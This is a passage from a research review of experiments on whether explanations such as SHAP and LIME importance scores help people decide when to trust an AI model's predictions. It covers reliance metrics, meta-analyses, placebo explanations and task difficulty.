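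Users also have to want to check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI system, while people who made more use of its explanations reported relying more. This doesn't show that checking reduced reliance, because distrust can also lead people to check. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

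### Measuring reliance

The simplest measures of reliance are the over-reliance rate, which is the share of the model's wrong predictions that people agree with, and the under-reliance rate, which is the share of its right predictions that they disagree with. These rates don't show whether the model influenced anyone, because a person who gives the same answer as the model might have given it anyway.

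Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer each case twice, before and after they see the prediction. They count only the cases in which the first answer differs from the model's, and define two shares:

- Helpful switches: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the model was right, the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
- Rightly kept answers: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the model was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer.

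They call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both would be 100 per cent for someone who always knew when to follow the model. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions like this:

| First answer | Model's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
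| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The share of helpful switches is 12 out of 30 (40 per cent), and the share of rightly kept answers is 7 out of 10 (70 per cent). The person was right 60 times at first and 69 times in the end.

The two shares should be read together. If an explanation raised the helpful switches from 12 to 18 and lowered the rightly kept answers from 7 to 5, accuracy would rise from 69 to 73 per cent, but only because the person switched more often, by 20 percentage points whether the model was right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Explanations that included examples led to more helpful switches than feature-based explanations, but to fewer rightly kept answers than no explanation at all.

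The word "over-reliance" can refer to different calculations. In the table, the person ends up agreeing with 13 of the model's 20 wrong answers, a rate of 65 per cent. If we count only cases where the person was right at first, the rate is 3 out of 10, or 30 per cent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives a formula that divides those 3 cases by all 40 initial disagreements, giving 7.5 per cent. Comparing over-reliance across experiments therefore requires checking the denominator.

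Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten reported the share of helpful switches, and 9 reported the share of answers that people were right to keep. Eight reported how often people agreed with the model, and 8 reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the model was right.

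Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people in many workplaces see the prediction from the start, and that people who commit to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Results from experiments that ask for an answer both before and after showing the prediction may therefore not carry over to those workplaces.

Fok and Weld have a more basic objection to grading people by outcomes. In the earlier example, ten identical applicants each have a predicted risk of 70 per cent. By the usual definition, an officer who refuses them all over-relies on the model for the three who would have repaid, although nobody could have picked them out. Fok and Weld would instead call it appropriate to follow the model whenever it can be expected to do better than the person. For example, an experienced photographer trusts a camera's automatic exposure except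 in unusual scenes such as snow. This standard is fairer to the person, but it requires researchers to estimate how well the person and the model would each do on every kind of case.

### Why higher accuracy can mislead

Accuracy can rise simply because people follow the model more. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person accepts 70 per cent of its answers whether they are right or wrong. When the person rejects a wrong answer, the other answer is right. Now suppose an explanation makes the person accept 85 per cent, again whether the answers are right or wrong:

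| | Accepts 70% | Accepts 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong predictions rejected, out of 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 62 | 71 |
| Wrong predictions accepted, out of 20 | 14 (70%) | 17 (85%) |

Accuracy rises by nine percentage points, but the person is no better at telling good predictions from bad ones. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general formula for somebody who can't tell them apart. If the model's accuracy is m and the person accepts a share A of its answers, then

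expected accuracy = A × m + (1 − A) × (1 − m)

With m at 0.8, every extra 10 percentage points of acceptance adds 6 points of accuracy. This person can reach at most 80 per cent, by accepting every prediction. An instruction to follow the model would achieve the same accuracy without an explanation or the person's judgement.

If a model is right in exactly half of the cases, following it more often cannot by itself improve people's accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues chose such a set of cases for their experiment on fake hotel reviews, although their model was 86 per cent accurate in general. The disadvantage is that people saw far more model errors than they would in normal use.

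How often people accept the model's predictions doesn't determine how accurate their decisions are either. Someone who accepts 68 of the 80 right predictions and 2 of the 20 wrong ones also accepts 70 per cent overall, but makes 86 right decisions instead of 62. With a model this accurate, someone who accepts 70 per cent of its predictions could be right anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent of the time.

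Two explanations can also raise accuracy by the same amount, one by leading people to accept fewer of a model's answers and the other by leading them to accept more. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, and people who accept half its answers and make the right decision half the time. With one explanation, people accept only 30 per cent of the answers, all of them correct. With another, they accept 90 per cent, and the 10 per cent they reject are all correct answers that they should have accepted. Accuracy rises to 60 per cent in both cases, but only the people with the first explanation become better at recognising when the model is right.

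*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these problems by defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the model's recommendation. People can lose accuracy by following the model too often or too rarely, or by failing to tell cases apart. In the example with the 80 per cent model, a person who accepts 70 per cent of its answers loses 18 points by following it too rarely. Doing better than 80 per cent would require telling right predictions from wrong ones.

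An experiment can test for this by comparing how often people follow right and wrong predictions. In the table above, the difference between the two rates is zero before and after the explanation. For the person who accepts 68 right predictions and 2 wrong ones, the rates are 85 and 10 per cent, a difference of 75 points. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice, so the improvement is not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

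## Do decisions become more accurate on average?

Importance scores probably make people's decisions slightly more accurate on average, but most of the improvement over unaided judgement comes from the model's predictions. The best evidence is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pooled the results of experiments from 27 articles. Participants made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan.

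Haag compared people who saw predictions with explanations to people who had no help, and to people who saw only the predictions (AI-only support). Only the second comparison shows what the explanations add. In the experiments in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), predictions generally made people more accurate, but explanations brought no clear further gain. Without the AI-only group, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

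To combine different tasks, Haag used the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of individual people's accuracy

| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions with explanations against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
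| Importance scores against AI-only support | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases against AI-only support | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Changes that would alter the prediction, against AI-only support | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The comparison with no help covers about 4,600 people, and the comparison with AI-only support covers about 7,700. Importance scores have the highest average of the three explanation types, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Haag also includes both global and local importance in this category.

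### How large is a difference of 0.09?

By a common convention, a standardised mean difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Suppose that people with AI-only support get 70 per cent of their decisions right on average, and that accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A difference of 0.09 would mean that explanations raise average accuracy to 70.9 per cent. A lender that makes 10,000 decisions a year would then get about 90 more of them right, or about 520 more if the difference were 0.52.

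The two groups' results also overlap almost completely. If individual results follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. With a difference of 0.52, this would happen 64 per cent of the time.

These conversions are rough because the standard deviation depends partly on the length of the test. If everyone has a 70 per cent chance of getting each question right, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 10 points on a test of 20 questions and 4.6 points on a test of 100. An improvement of one percentage point would therefore be about 0.1 standard deviations on the short test and 0.2 on the long one.

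Single experiments are usually too small to detect such a gain. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, researchers would need about 1,900 people per group, compared with about 60 for a difference of 0.52. An experiment with 80 people per group that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence against a gain of this size. If a small experiment does find a significant effect, the estimate is probably too high or the task was unusually favourable.

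Lenders care about more than accuracy. Haag did not pool results on decision time or on what people learned over the longer term, so a one-point gain in accuracy could come with slower decisions.

### Better studies found smaller gains

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common concerns were poor information about how researchers assigned people to groups, the removal of participants after assignment, and selective reporting. The difference between explanations and AI-only support grew with the risk:

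| Risk of bias | Number of studies in the whole review | Difference from AI-only support |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

The figure for low-risk studies was not significantly different from zero (interval −0.04 to 0.14). When Haag removed only the high-risk studies, the overall difference fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant (interval −0.01 to 0.15). The true gain is therefore probably smaller than 0.09, as Haag concludes. It could still be above zero, because the interval for the low-risk studies includes 0.09. There were only four high-risk studies, so the pattern may also be partly due to their particular tasks.

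These ratings cover all types of explanation together, so they don't show how well importance scores do in the best studies. They also involve some judgement. Haag rated a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan, because researchers in many of these fields rarely publish one.

Haag estimated that chance accounted for half of the variation between experiments in the comparison with AI-only support. Most of the other half came from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the average gain was 0.10 and the share not explained by chance fell to 15 per cent, so most of the remaining results are compatible with a single small gain.

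Some explanations made decisions less accurate. Haag describes an experiment by Kevin Bauer and colleagues in which people used a model's predictions of who would repay to decide whether to invest in borrowers. Adding LIME scores changed how much weight people gave to the borrowers' characteristics, which sometimes made their decisions less accurate than when they saw only the predictions.

Haag suggests that explanations help when their format suits the thinking a task requires, an idea from cognitive fit theory. For example, a chart showing why the model made a prediction might suit a quick diagnosis, while hypothetical changes might suit someone exploring how a system works. The theory is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it because it didn't measure how well each format suited its task.

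### Comparison with other meta-analyses

An earlier meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) covered nine articles. According to Haag, it found a similarly small gain over AI-only support, but the gain was not statistically significant, probably because there were so few articles. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations and decisions, adds that explanations in that analysis helped more with text than with tables of data. If so, explanations would help a loan officer reading a table of facts about an applicant less than someone reading reviews, but nine articles are too few to establish this firmly.

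A broader study, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found no benefit from explanations. People with an AI system did better than people working alone by 0.62 when the system gave explanations and by 0.65 when it didn't, and these figures do not differ significantly.

This meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, not 370 studies, as Guo and colleagues describe it. An experiment that tests three displays and measures performance in two ways, for example, can contribute six effect sizes. Of the 370 effect sizes, 142 involved explanations.

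Vaccaro and colleagues' figures are also less direct evidence than Haag's. Haag's comparison with AI-only support uses groups that did the same task with the same model in the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that used explanations with others that did not. If researchers tended to add explanations when a task was difficult or a model was weak, the explanations could look useless even if they helped. Their result is therefore compatible with a gain of 0.09, but it makes a large and general benefit unlikely.

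They found that people with an AI system did worse on average, by 0.23, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which shows why an improvement over unaided people is a low standard. They describe experiments by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues in which people did two tasks with help from a model that was 73 per cent accurate. People's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews rose from 55 per cent to 69 per cent, which was still below the model's. Their accuracy at classifying birds rose from 81 per cent to 90 per cent, which was higher than people or the model achieved alone.

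*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments involving generative AI, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, and this gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

This is the most favourable of the pooled results, but it is weak evidence about importance scores because the analysis combines all kinds of explanation and again compares different experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and warn that experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways. They also made many such comparisons without correcting for how many they made, which makes it more likely that some of the differences are due to chance.

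### Spotting fake hotel reviews

One of the largest gains in accuracy from importance scores came from an experiment by Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, which asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other online workers had written the fake ones. Each participant saw three examples with the answers, then judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Each group had 80 participants.

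The model was linear, with a coefficient for each word, and it classified 87 per cent of the reviews correctly. Lai and Tan made a heatmap by highlighting the ten words with the largest coefficients in each review, using darker blue for larger ones. They left out the signs, so the colours did not show whether a word suggested a genuine review or a fake one.

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
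|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without help, people did little better than guessing at which reviews were fake. Seeing the model's prediction raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding the heatmap raised it by about 11 more. A heatmap without the prediction helped only slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small benefit depended on the practice examples. One participant had noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a fake example and looked for the same pattern in the other reviews.

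Lai and Tan also showed some people a random heatmap, which highlighted the same number of words but chose them at random. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated how much each display added to accuracy, compared with the prediction alone:

| Display | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real heatmap | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
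| Random heatmap | 7 | 3 to 10 |

Most of the gain from the real heatmap therefore also appeared with meaningless highlighting. Highlighting the right words may account for the remaining 3 points, but the intervals overlap, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

A random heatmap can raise accuracy by making people follow the model more often, even though it can't help them understand the review or the model. Following the model more often is a good policy when it is right 87 per cent of the time. People followed 73.4 per cent of the predictions with a random heatmap and 78.7 per cent with a real one. Lai and Tan found this difference statistically significant, so people did respond to which words were highlighted.

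The formula from the previous section shows how much accuracy people would gain just by following the model this often, without telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. With the real heatmap, the expected accuracy is

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

or 71.2 per cent. The actual figure was 72.5 per cent, so the frequency with which people followed the model accounts for nearly all of their accuracy.

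Other information had a similar effect regardless of its content. Lai and Tan told one group, falsely, that the model was only about 50 per cent accurate. A model with that accuracy would be useless for a yes-or-no question, yet these people followed it more often, and made more accurate decisions, than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. When Lai and Tan added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", the accuracy of people's decisions fell by about 7 percentage points, to roughly that of people shown only the prediction. People seem to have taken the presence of a percentage as a reason to trust the model until the wording made its meaning clear.

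### Why explanations did not help with product reviews

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, deliberately chose a model about as accurate as the participants. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether book or beer reviews were positive or negative. Some explanations highlighted only words supporting the model's preferred answer, others highlighted words supporting each answer, and an adaptive version switched between the two. Experts wrote another set of explanations.

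People were more accurate with the model's help than people or the model alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, explanations changed accuracy by anywhere from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 2. The 2-point loss came from highlighting support for both answers in the beer reviews.

The relative accuracy of people and models explains much of the contrast with the hotel reviews. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements. An explanation that makes people switch to the model's answer more often, whether or not the model is right, then gains as many right answers as it loses. But when somebody is only guessing whether a hotel review is fake, a model that is right 87 per cent of the time is also right in about 87 per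 cent of their disagreements, so almost any encouragement to follow it will help.

Bansal and colleagues had noticed that, in earlier research, explanations improved accuracy only in experiments where the model alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person and model together. The hotel reviews fit this pattern, since the model was 87 per cent accurate and people reached 74.6 per cent with the most effective display. In such a task, people would have been even more accurate if they had accepted every prediction.

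The tasks also differ in how much people can learn from the explanation. Most people can tell whether a beer review is positive by reading it, so they learn little from seeing "delicious" highlighted. This fits the earlier finding that most of these explanations added almost no information to people's decisions. For the hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the improvement that an ideal reasoner could get from the text. The heatmaps and similar reviews each contained enough information to achieve 40 to 50 per cent of that improvement, so people had much more to gain.

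Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the poor result for product reviews by first having a small group make decisions without explanations.

The control groups also differed. People in Bansal and colleagues' AI-only group saw the model's confidence in each prediction, whereas Lai and Tan's saw only the prediction. Confidence already gives people a reason to trust some predictions more than others, which leaves less for an explanation to add. Haag's average of 0.09 combines both kinds of control group, so it does not measure how much explanations add once people can see the model's confidence.

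### Placebo explanations

Experiments can use random importance scores the way drug trials use placebos, to separate the effect of real scores from the effect of seeing any scores. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used random scores in an experiment with 796 online workers.

Participants compared two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and they tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer. Participants saw each model's importance scores in bar charts, which had the same format whichever method produced the scores. Some charts showed SHAP scores, others showed the coefficients of a linear model (ridge or lasso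 regression), and the placebo charts showed random numbers.

Each person saw one type of chart and one of two versions of the data. The dense version had 19 numerical features, and the sparse version had eight more, most of them for categories.

| Chart | Right answers, dense data | Right answers, sparse data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
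| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. On the sparse data, people shown SHAP scores beat that by 19.5 points, but people shown random scores as a placebo also beat it by 10 points. Compared with the placebo, SHAP added 9.3 points on the sparse data and 3.1 points on the dense data. With about 100 people in each group, the gain on the dense data could be due to chance.

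Random scores contain no information about the models, so the 60.2 per cent must come from something else. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people looked at the prediction errors, which were also on the screen, although the instructions had told them not to choose the model with the smaller error. Always choosing that model would have given the right answer in six of the ten sparse comparisons and five of the ten dense ones, which is close to the results with random scores. Without a placebo group, researchers would probably have attributed this effect to the charts.

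Real scores could also be worse than random ones. On the sparse data, people who saw the ridge coefficients were 13.5 percentage points less accurate than people who saw random numbers. These coefficients were the model's own, so unfaithful scores can't explain the lower accuracy. The number of features shown made no clear difference either.

The result for SHAP on the sparse data is the best sign in these experiments that people can use the content of importance scores. But choosing between two models is a task for developers, and someone who can tell which model learned from the wrong city can't necessarily tell whether a single prediction is wrong.

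### How much depends on the scores themselves?

In the hotel review experiment, accuracy rose from 51.1 per cent without help to 72.5 per cent with a prediction and a heatmap, a gain of 21.4 points. The prediction accounts for about 11 of these points, and highlighting words at random accounts for about 7. The remaining 3 or 4 points may depend on which words the heatmap highlighted.

Those proportions would be different for other tasks. In the product review experiments, there was almost no gain, and in the Airbnb experiment, SHAP clearly beat random scores on one version of the data. But the experiments show that a comparison with AI-only support is not enough to establish that people used the information in an explanation, because part of the effect of adding a chart may come from its mere presence.

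A developer can find out how much of a gain comes from the scores themselves by giving one group charts with random scores. Random scores should be used only in a test, because they could mislead people making real decisions. Another group should see the model's confidence or a plain statement of its accuracy. For the hotel reviews, one sentence about accuracy did at least as well as the heatmap, and it would be much simpler to produce. Haag's average of 0.11 for importance scores comes from comparisons with AI-only support, so it includes any gain that random scores would also have produced.

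## Do people catch wrong predictions, or follow them more?

People follow a model's right predictions more often than its wrong ones, but in most experiments with members of the public, importance scores have not widened that gap. Some ways of displaying the scores lead people to follow the model more often whether it is right or wrong. The scores seem to help people catch errors mainly when the decision is easy enough to make without the model.

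### Changing an answer after seeing the model

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that record people's answers before and after they see the model's prediction. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 274 people used reference pictures to name the bird species in 12 photographs. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. The model identified seven of the 12 birds correctly, close to the participants' own accuracy.

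One group had AI-only support. The others also saw a SHAP heatmap, two similar photographs from the training data, or similar photographs with heatmaps on them. The table shows how often people corrected a wrong first answer when the model was right, and how often they gave up a right first answer when the model was wrong:

| Shown with the suggestion | Corrected a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer | Difference in points |
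|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 11% | 30 |
| Heatmap | 33% | 16% | 17 |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 21% | 28 |
| Similar photographs with heatmaps | 50% | 27% | 23 |

A useful heatmap would widen the difference. Here the difference narrowed from 30 points to 17, although the heatmap group's results did not differ reliably from the AI-only group's. Final accuracy was 65.5 per cent with heatmaps and 66.9 per cent with the suggestion alone.

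In a second part of the experiment, people guessed what the model would answer for four new photographs. When the model was wrong, people with good examples guessed its answer correctly 34 percentage points more often than people with good heatmaps. But in the first part, people who saw examples had abandoned more right answers than people who saw no examples, so being able to predict the model's output did not protect them from its mistakes.

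Importance scores did better in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on fake hotel reviews. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reports that people who saw the scores made helpful switches more often than people with AI-only support, and that the share of right answers they kept did not change significantly. The task used text and had only two possible answers, so the type of task may matter.

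### The same scores as a table, a chart or a text

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. An AI model was right about 11 of the students. Of the 283 participants in the analysis, 72 saw only the AI model's predictions. The others also saw importance scores, shown as coloured cells in the table of the student's data (74 people), a bar chart (63) or a written text (74).

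People's accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after they saw the model's prediction. They were somewhat selective about following it. When the model disagreed with their first answer, they switched 48 per cent of the time if the model was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong.

Texts were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. Among people with AI experience, the figures for texts were 51 and 37 per cent. Those with AI experience who saw a bar chart switched more often when the model was wrong (59 per cent) than when it was right (53 per cent). Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically, and some of the groups were small.

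The study also changed the model between its two rounds, so part of the apparent effect of the format may come from that change. In the first round, which covered AI-only support and the coloured cells, the researchers fixed the model's answers in advance and then derived scores to fit them. The second round, which covered the texts and bar charts, used a trained model and SHAP scores.

Many people barely looked at the explanations. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87 per cent of participants missed it. The model agreed with everyone's first answer in that case. Throughout the study, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the model agreed with them. If people skip the explanation whenever they agree with the prediction, they can't use it to catch a mistake they share with the model.

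### Can scores cause harm?

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for harmful effects of explanations. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, before and after seeing a model's answer. Of these people, 102 also saw SHAP scores. The original model was 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it misjudged half of the cars.

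With such a poor model, people changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones, on average 1.0 times in 12 cars compared with 0.6. Matschak and colleagues argue that scores make a model seem transparent, so people consider it more competent and more responsible for the result, and that both beliefs lead them to accept its errors.

In the study's statistical analysis, perceived transparency had a direct association of −0.255 with harmful switches, so people who felt they understood the model were less likely to be misled, other things being equal. But it also had an indirect association of +0.428 through trust and responsibility. The total association was +0.173, so people who perceived more transparency tended to make more harmful switches overall.

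The theory is plausible, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that the scores did harm. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the scores, but they only measured people's feelings about the model, in a questionnaire after the task. Someone who had often followed the model might have called it competent for that reason. The correlation between seeing scores and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200.

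### Choosing whether to use the model at all

People can also hand a decision over to a model without examining each prediction. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 236 online workers who estimated Dutch house prices. Participants first practised on 40 houses, with feedback on the true price. Depending on their group, they saw predictions with no explanation, with SHAP scores or with one of two kinds of hypothetical change to the house. For each of 30 further houses, they chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the model. Their chance of winning a £50 gift card depended on the errors in the estimates.

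People shown SHAP scores chose the model about as often as people shown no explanations. The only explanation that made a significant difference gave ranges of changes that would lower the predicted price by a set amount. It led people to choose the model more often, but not when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features.

The null result for SHAP is weak evidence because each group had only about 60 people. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the model was often sensible. But Röber and colleagues did not report choices separately for accurate and inaccurate predictions, so we can't tell whether any explanation helped people recognise when it wasn't.

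### Easy and hard decisions

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect of importance scores depends on how difficult a decision is. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All participants saw a model's prediction above the text, and 97 of them also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted most for and against that prediction.

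The researchers chose 14 biographies that the model had misclassified and for which most volunteers in a pilot had disagreed with it. Each participant judged nine of these without help and the other five with the model's help. They also saw 14 right predictions, so the model appeared to be about 74 per cent accurate. The answers people gave without help determined the difficulty of each biography:

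difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most common answer − 0.2) / 0.8

The difficulty ranges from 0, when everyone chooses the same profession, to 1, when people guess at random among the five. Zhang and colleagues called a biography easy if its difficulty was below 0.25, meaning more than 80 per cent of people agreed on the answer, and hard if it was above 0.5, meaning fewer than 60 per cent did.

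People followed wrong predictions more often as difficulty rose, and the increase was steeper with highlighted words. The statistical model's coefficients imply that, for the easiest biography, the odds of following a wrong prediction were about 2.4 times as high without highlighting as with it. The odds were equal at a difficulty of about 0.5. For the hardest biography, at 0.66, the odds without highlighting were about 0.7 times those with it, so highlighting may have made people more likely to follow a wrong prediction.

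Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use highlighting to check a prediction only if they already have a good idea of the answer. Suppose a biography clearly describes a surgeon, but the model predicts "professor" and highlights "university". A reader who has just seen three sentences about operations can dismiss that word. If the biography could describe either profession, the word looks like a good reason to choose "professor".

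The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The effect of highlighting on agreement with wrong predictions varied with difficulty to a statistically significant degree (p = 0.039), but its effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared people's answers with those they gave without help, highlighting had no significant effect in any group. They analysed only the model's errors, so highlighting might have made people reject right predictions too.

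An earlier experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin had a similar result. According to Zhang and colleagues, importance scores led to more appropriate reliance in a task people knew something about, but not in one they knew little about. If this holds generally, scores would suit someone who supervises many simple decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. They would be less useful for the borderline loan applications where an officer most wants help.

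### What leads people to overrule the model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half classified biographies into the same five professions. Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model that was correct on ten of them.

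People saw LIME scores for eight of the cases. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. With LIME scores, people were right 60.6 per cent of the time for incomes and 64.4 per cent for biographies, close to the 61.1 and 60.0 per cent they achieved alone. With similar cases, they were right about 71 per cent of the time in both tasks, more often than people or the model alone.

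The counts for the two tasks together show where the difference arose:

| First answer and prediction | Right in the end, with LIME scores | Right in the end, with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, model wrong | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Person wrong, model right | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the scores increased over-reliance. But nobody in the study saw the AI's predictions without explanations, so people might have given up just as many right answers with the predictions alone. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is sounder, though it is based on few cases, and most participants used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts.

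The recordings suggest that three kinds of intuition led people to overrule the model. One was a strong feeling about the answer itself. For example, a participant who knew something about private haulage ignored the model's prediction for a truck driver because such drivers can earn a lot. People with weaker intuitions turned to the explanation and tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong.

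People also used their intuitions about features to judge predictions. One noticed that the model had used "university" but not "adjunct", and took this as evidence against "professor". Importance scores are supposed to help in this way, but some people rejected a correct prediction because they disagreed with the exact weight of one feature.

Finally, people looked for signs that the model was unreliable on the current case. Showing them similar cases made this easy because it revealed the model's past mistakes. When people's first answer was right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 13 of 15 times if the model had also been wrong about both similar cases, and 7 of 13 times if it had been right about both. Importance scores can also indicate that a prediction is unreliable, when the evidence for and against it nearly cancels out, but people rarely noticed this.

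The scores sometimes interfered with people's own judgement. One participant said the coloured words encouraged them to scan the highlights instead of reading the biography. People lost 18 right answers when they had LIME scores. They gave up eight after admitting they were unsure, and six because the explanation seemed reasonable. In the other four cases, they thought the highlighted words made little sense but followed the model anyway.

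In the bird experiment, seeing similar cases did not help people resist the model's errors. The example photographs had no labels, so people could see that the pictures looked alike but not whether the model had classified them correctly. Chen and colleagues' examples may therefore have helped because they showed the model's record on similar cases.

### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people choose whether to check a prediction by weighing the effort against the benefit. On this view, over-reliance isn't an unavoidable bias. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

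chance the model is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a lender's model is wrong about one applicant in five, and each error costs $200. A check that reveals half of the errors is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = $20 per applicant. If studying a bar chart reveals only one error in fifty, it is worth 0.2 × 0.02 × 200 = $0.80 per applicant. An officer paid $30 an hour earns that in less than two minutes, so even a careful officer might reasonably ignore the chart.

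Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI system to find the exit of a maze. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes how they varied the effort needed to check the AI's suggested route, by using easy, medium and hard mazes and explaining the route in several ways. Turn-by-turn directions took as much work to check as solving the maze. A red line on the maze was easier to follow, and a line that changed from red to blue where the route hit a wall made the error obvious.

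The coloured routes reduced over-reliance, especially in the hardest mazes, and the reduction was greater when the error was easier to see. They made no difference in easy mazes, because people could just as easily find the exit themselves. The directions did not reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty.

In another experiment, people over-relied less when a right answer earned a larger bonus. In the last experiment, people could solve a maze alone for a set payment or accept less money in return for help. They gave up more money for help with harder mazes, and valued a simple explanation more than a complex one.

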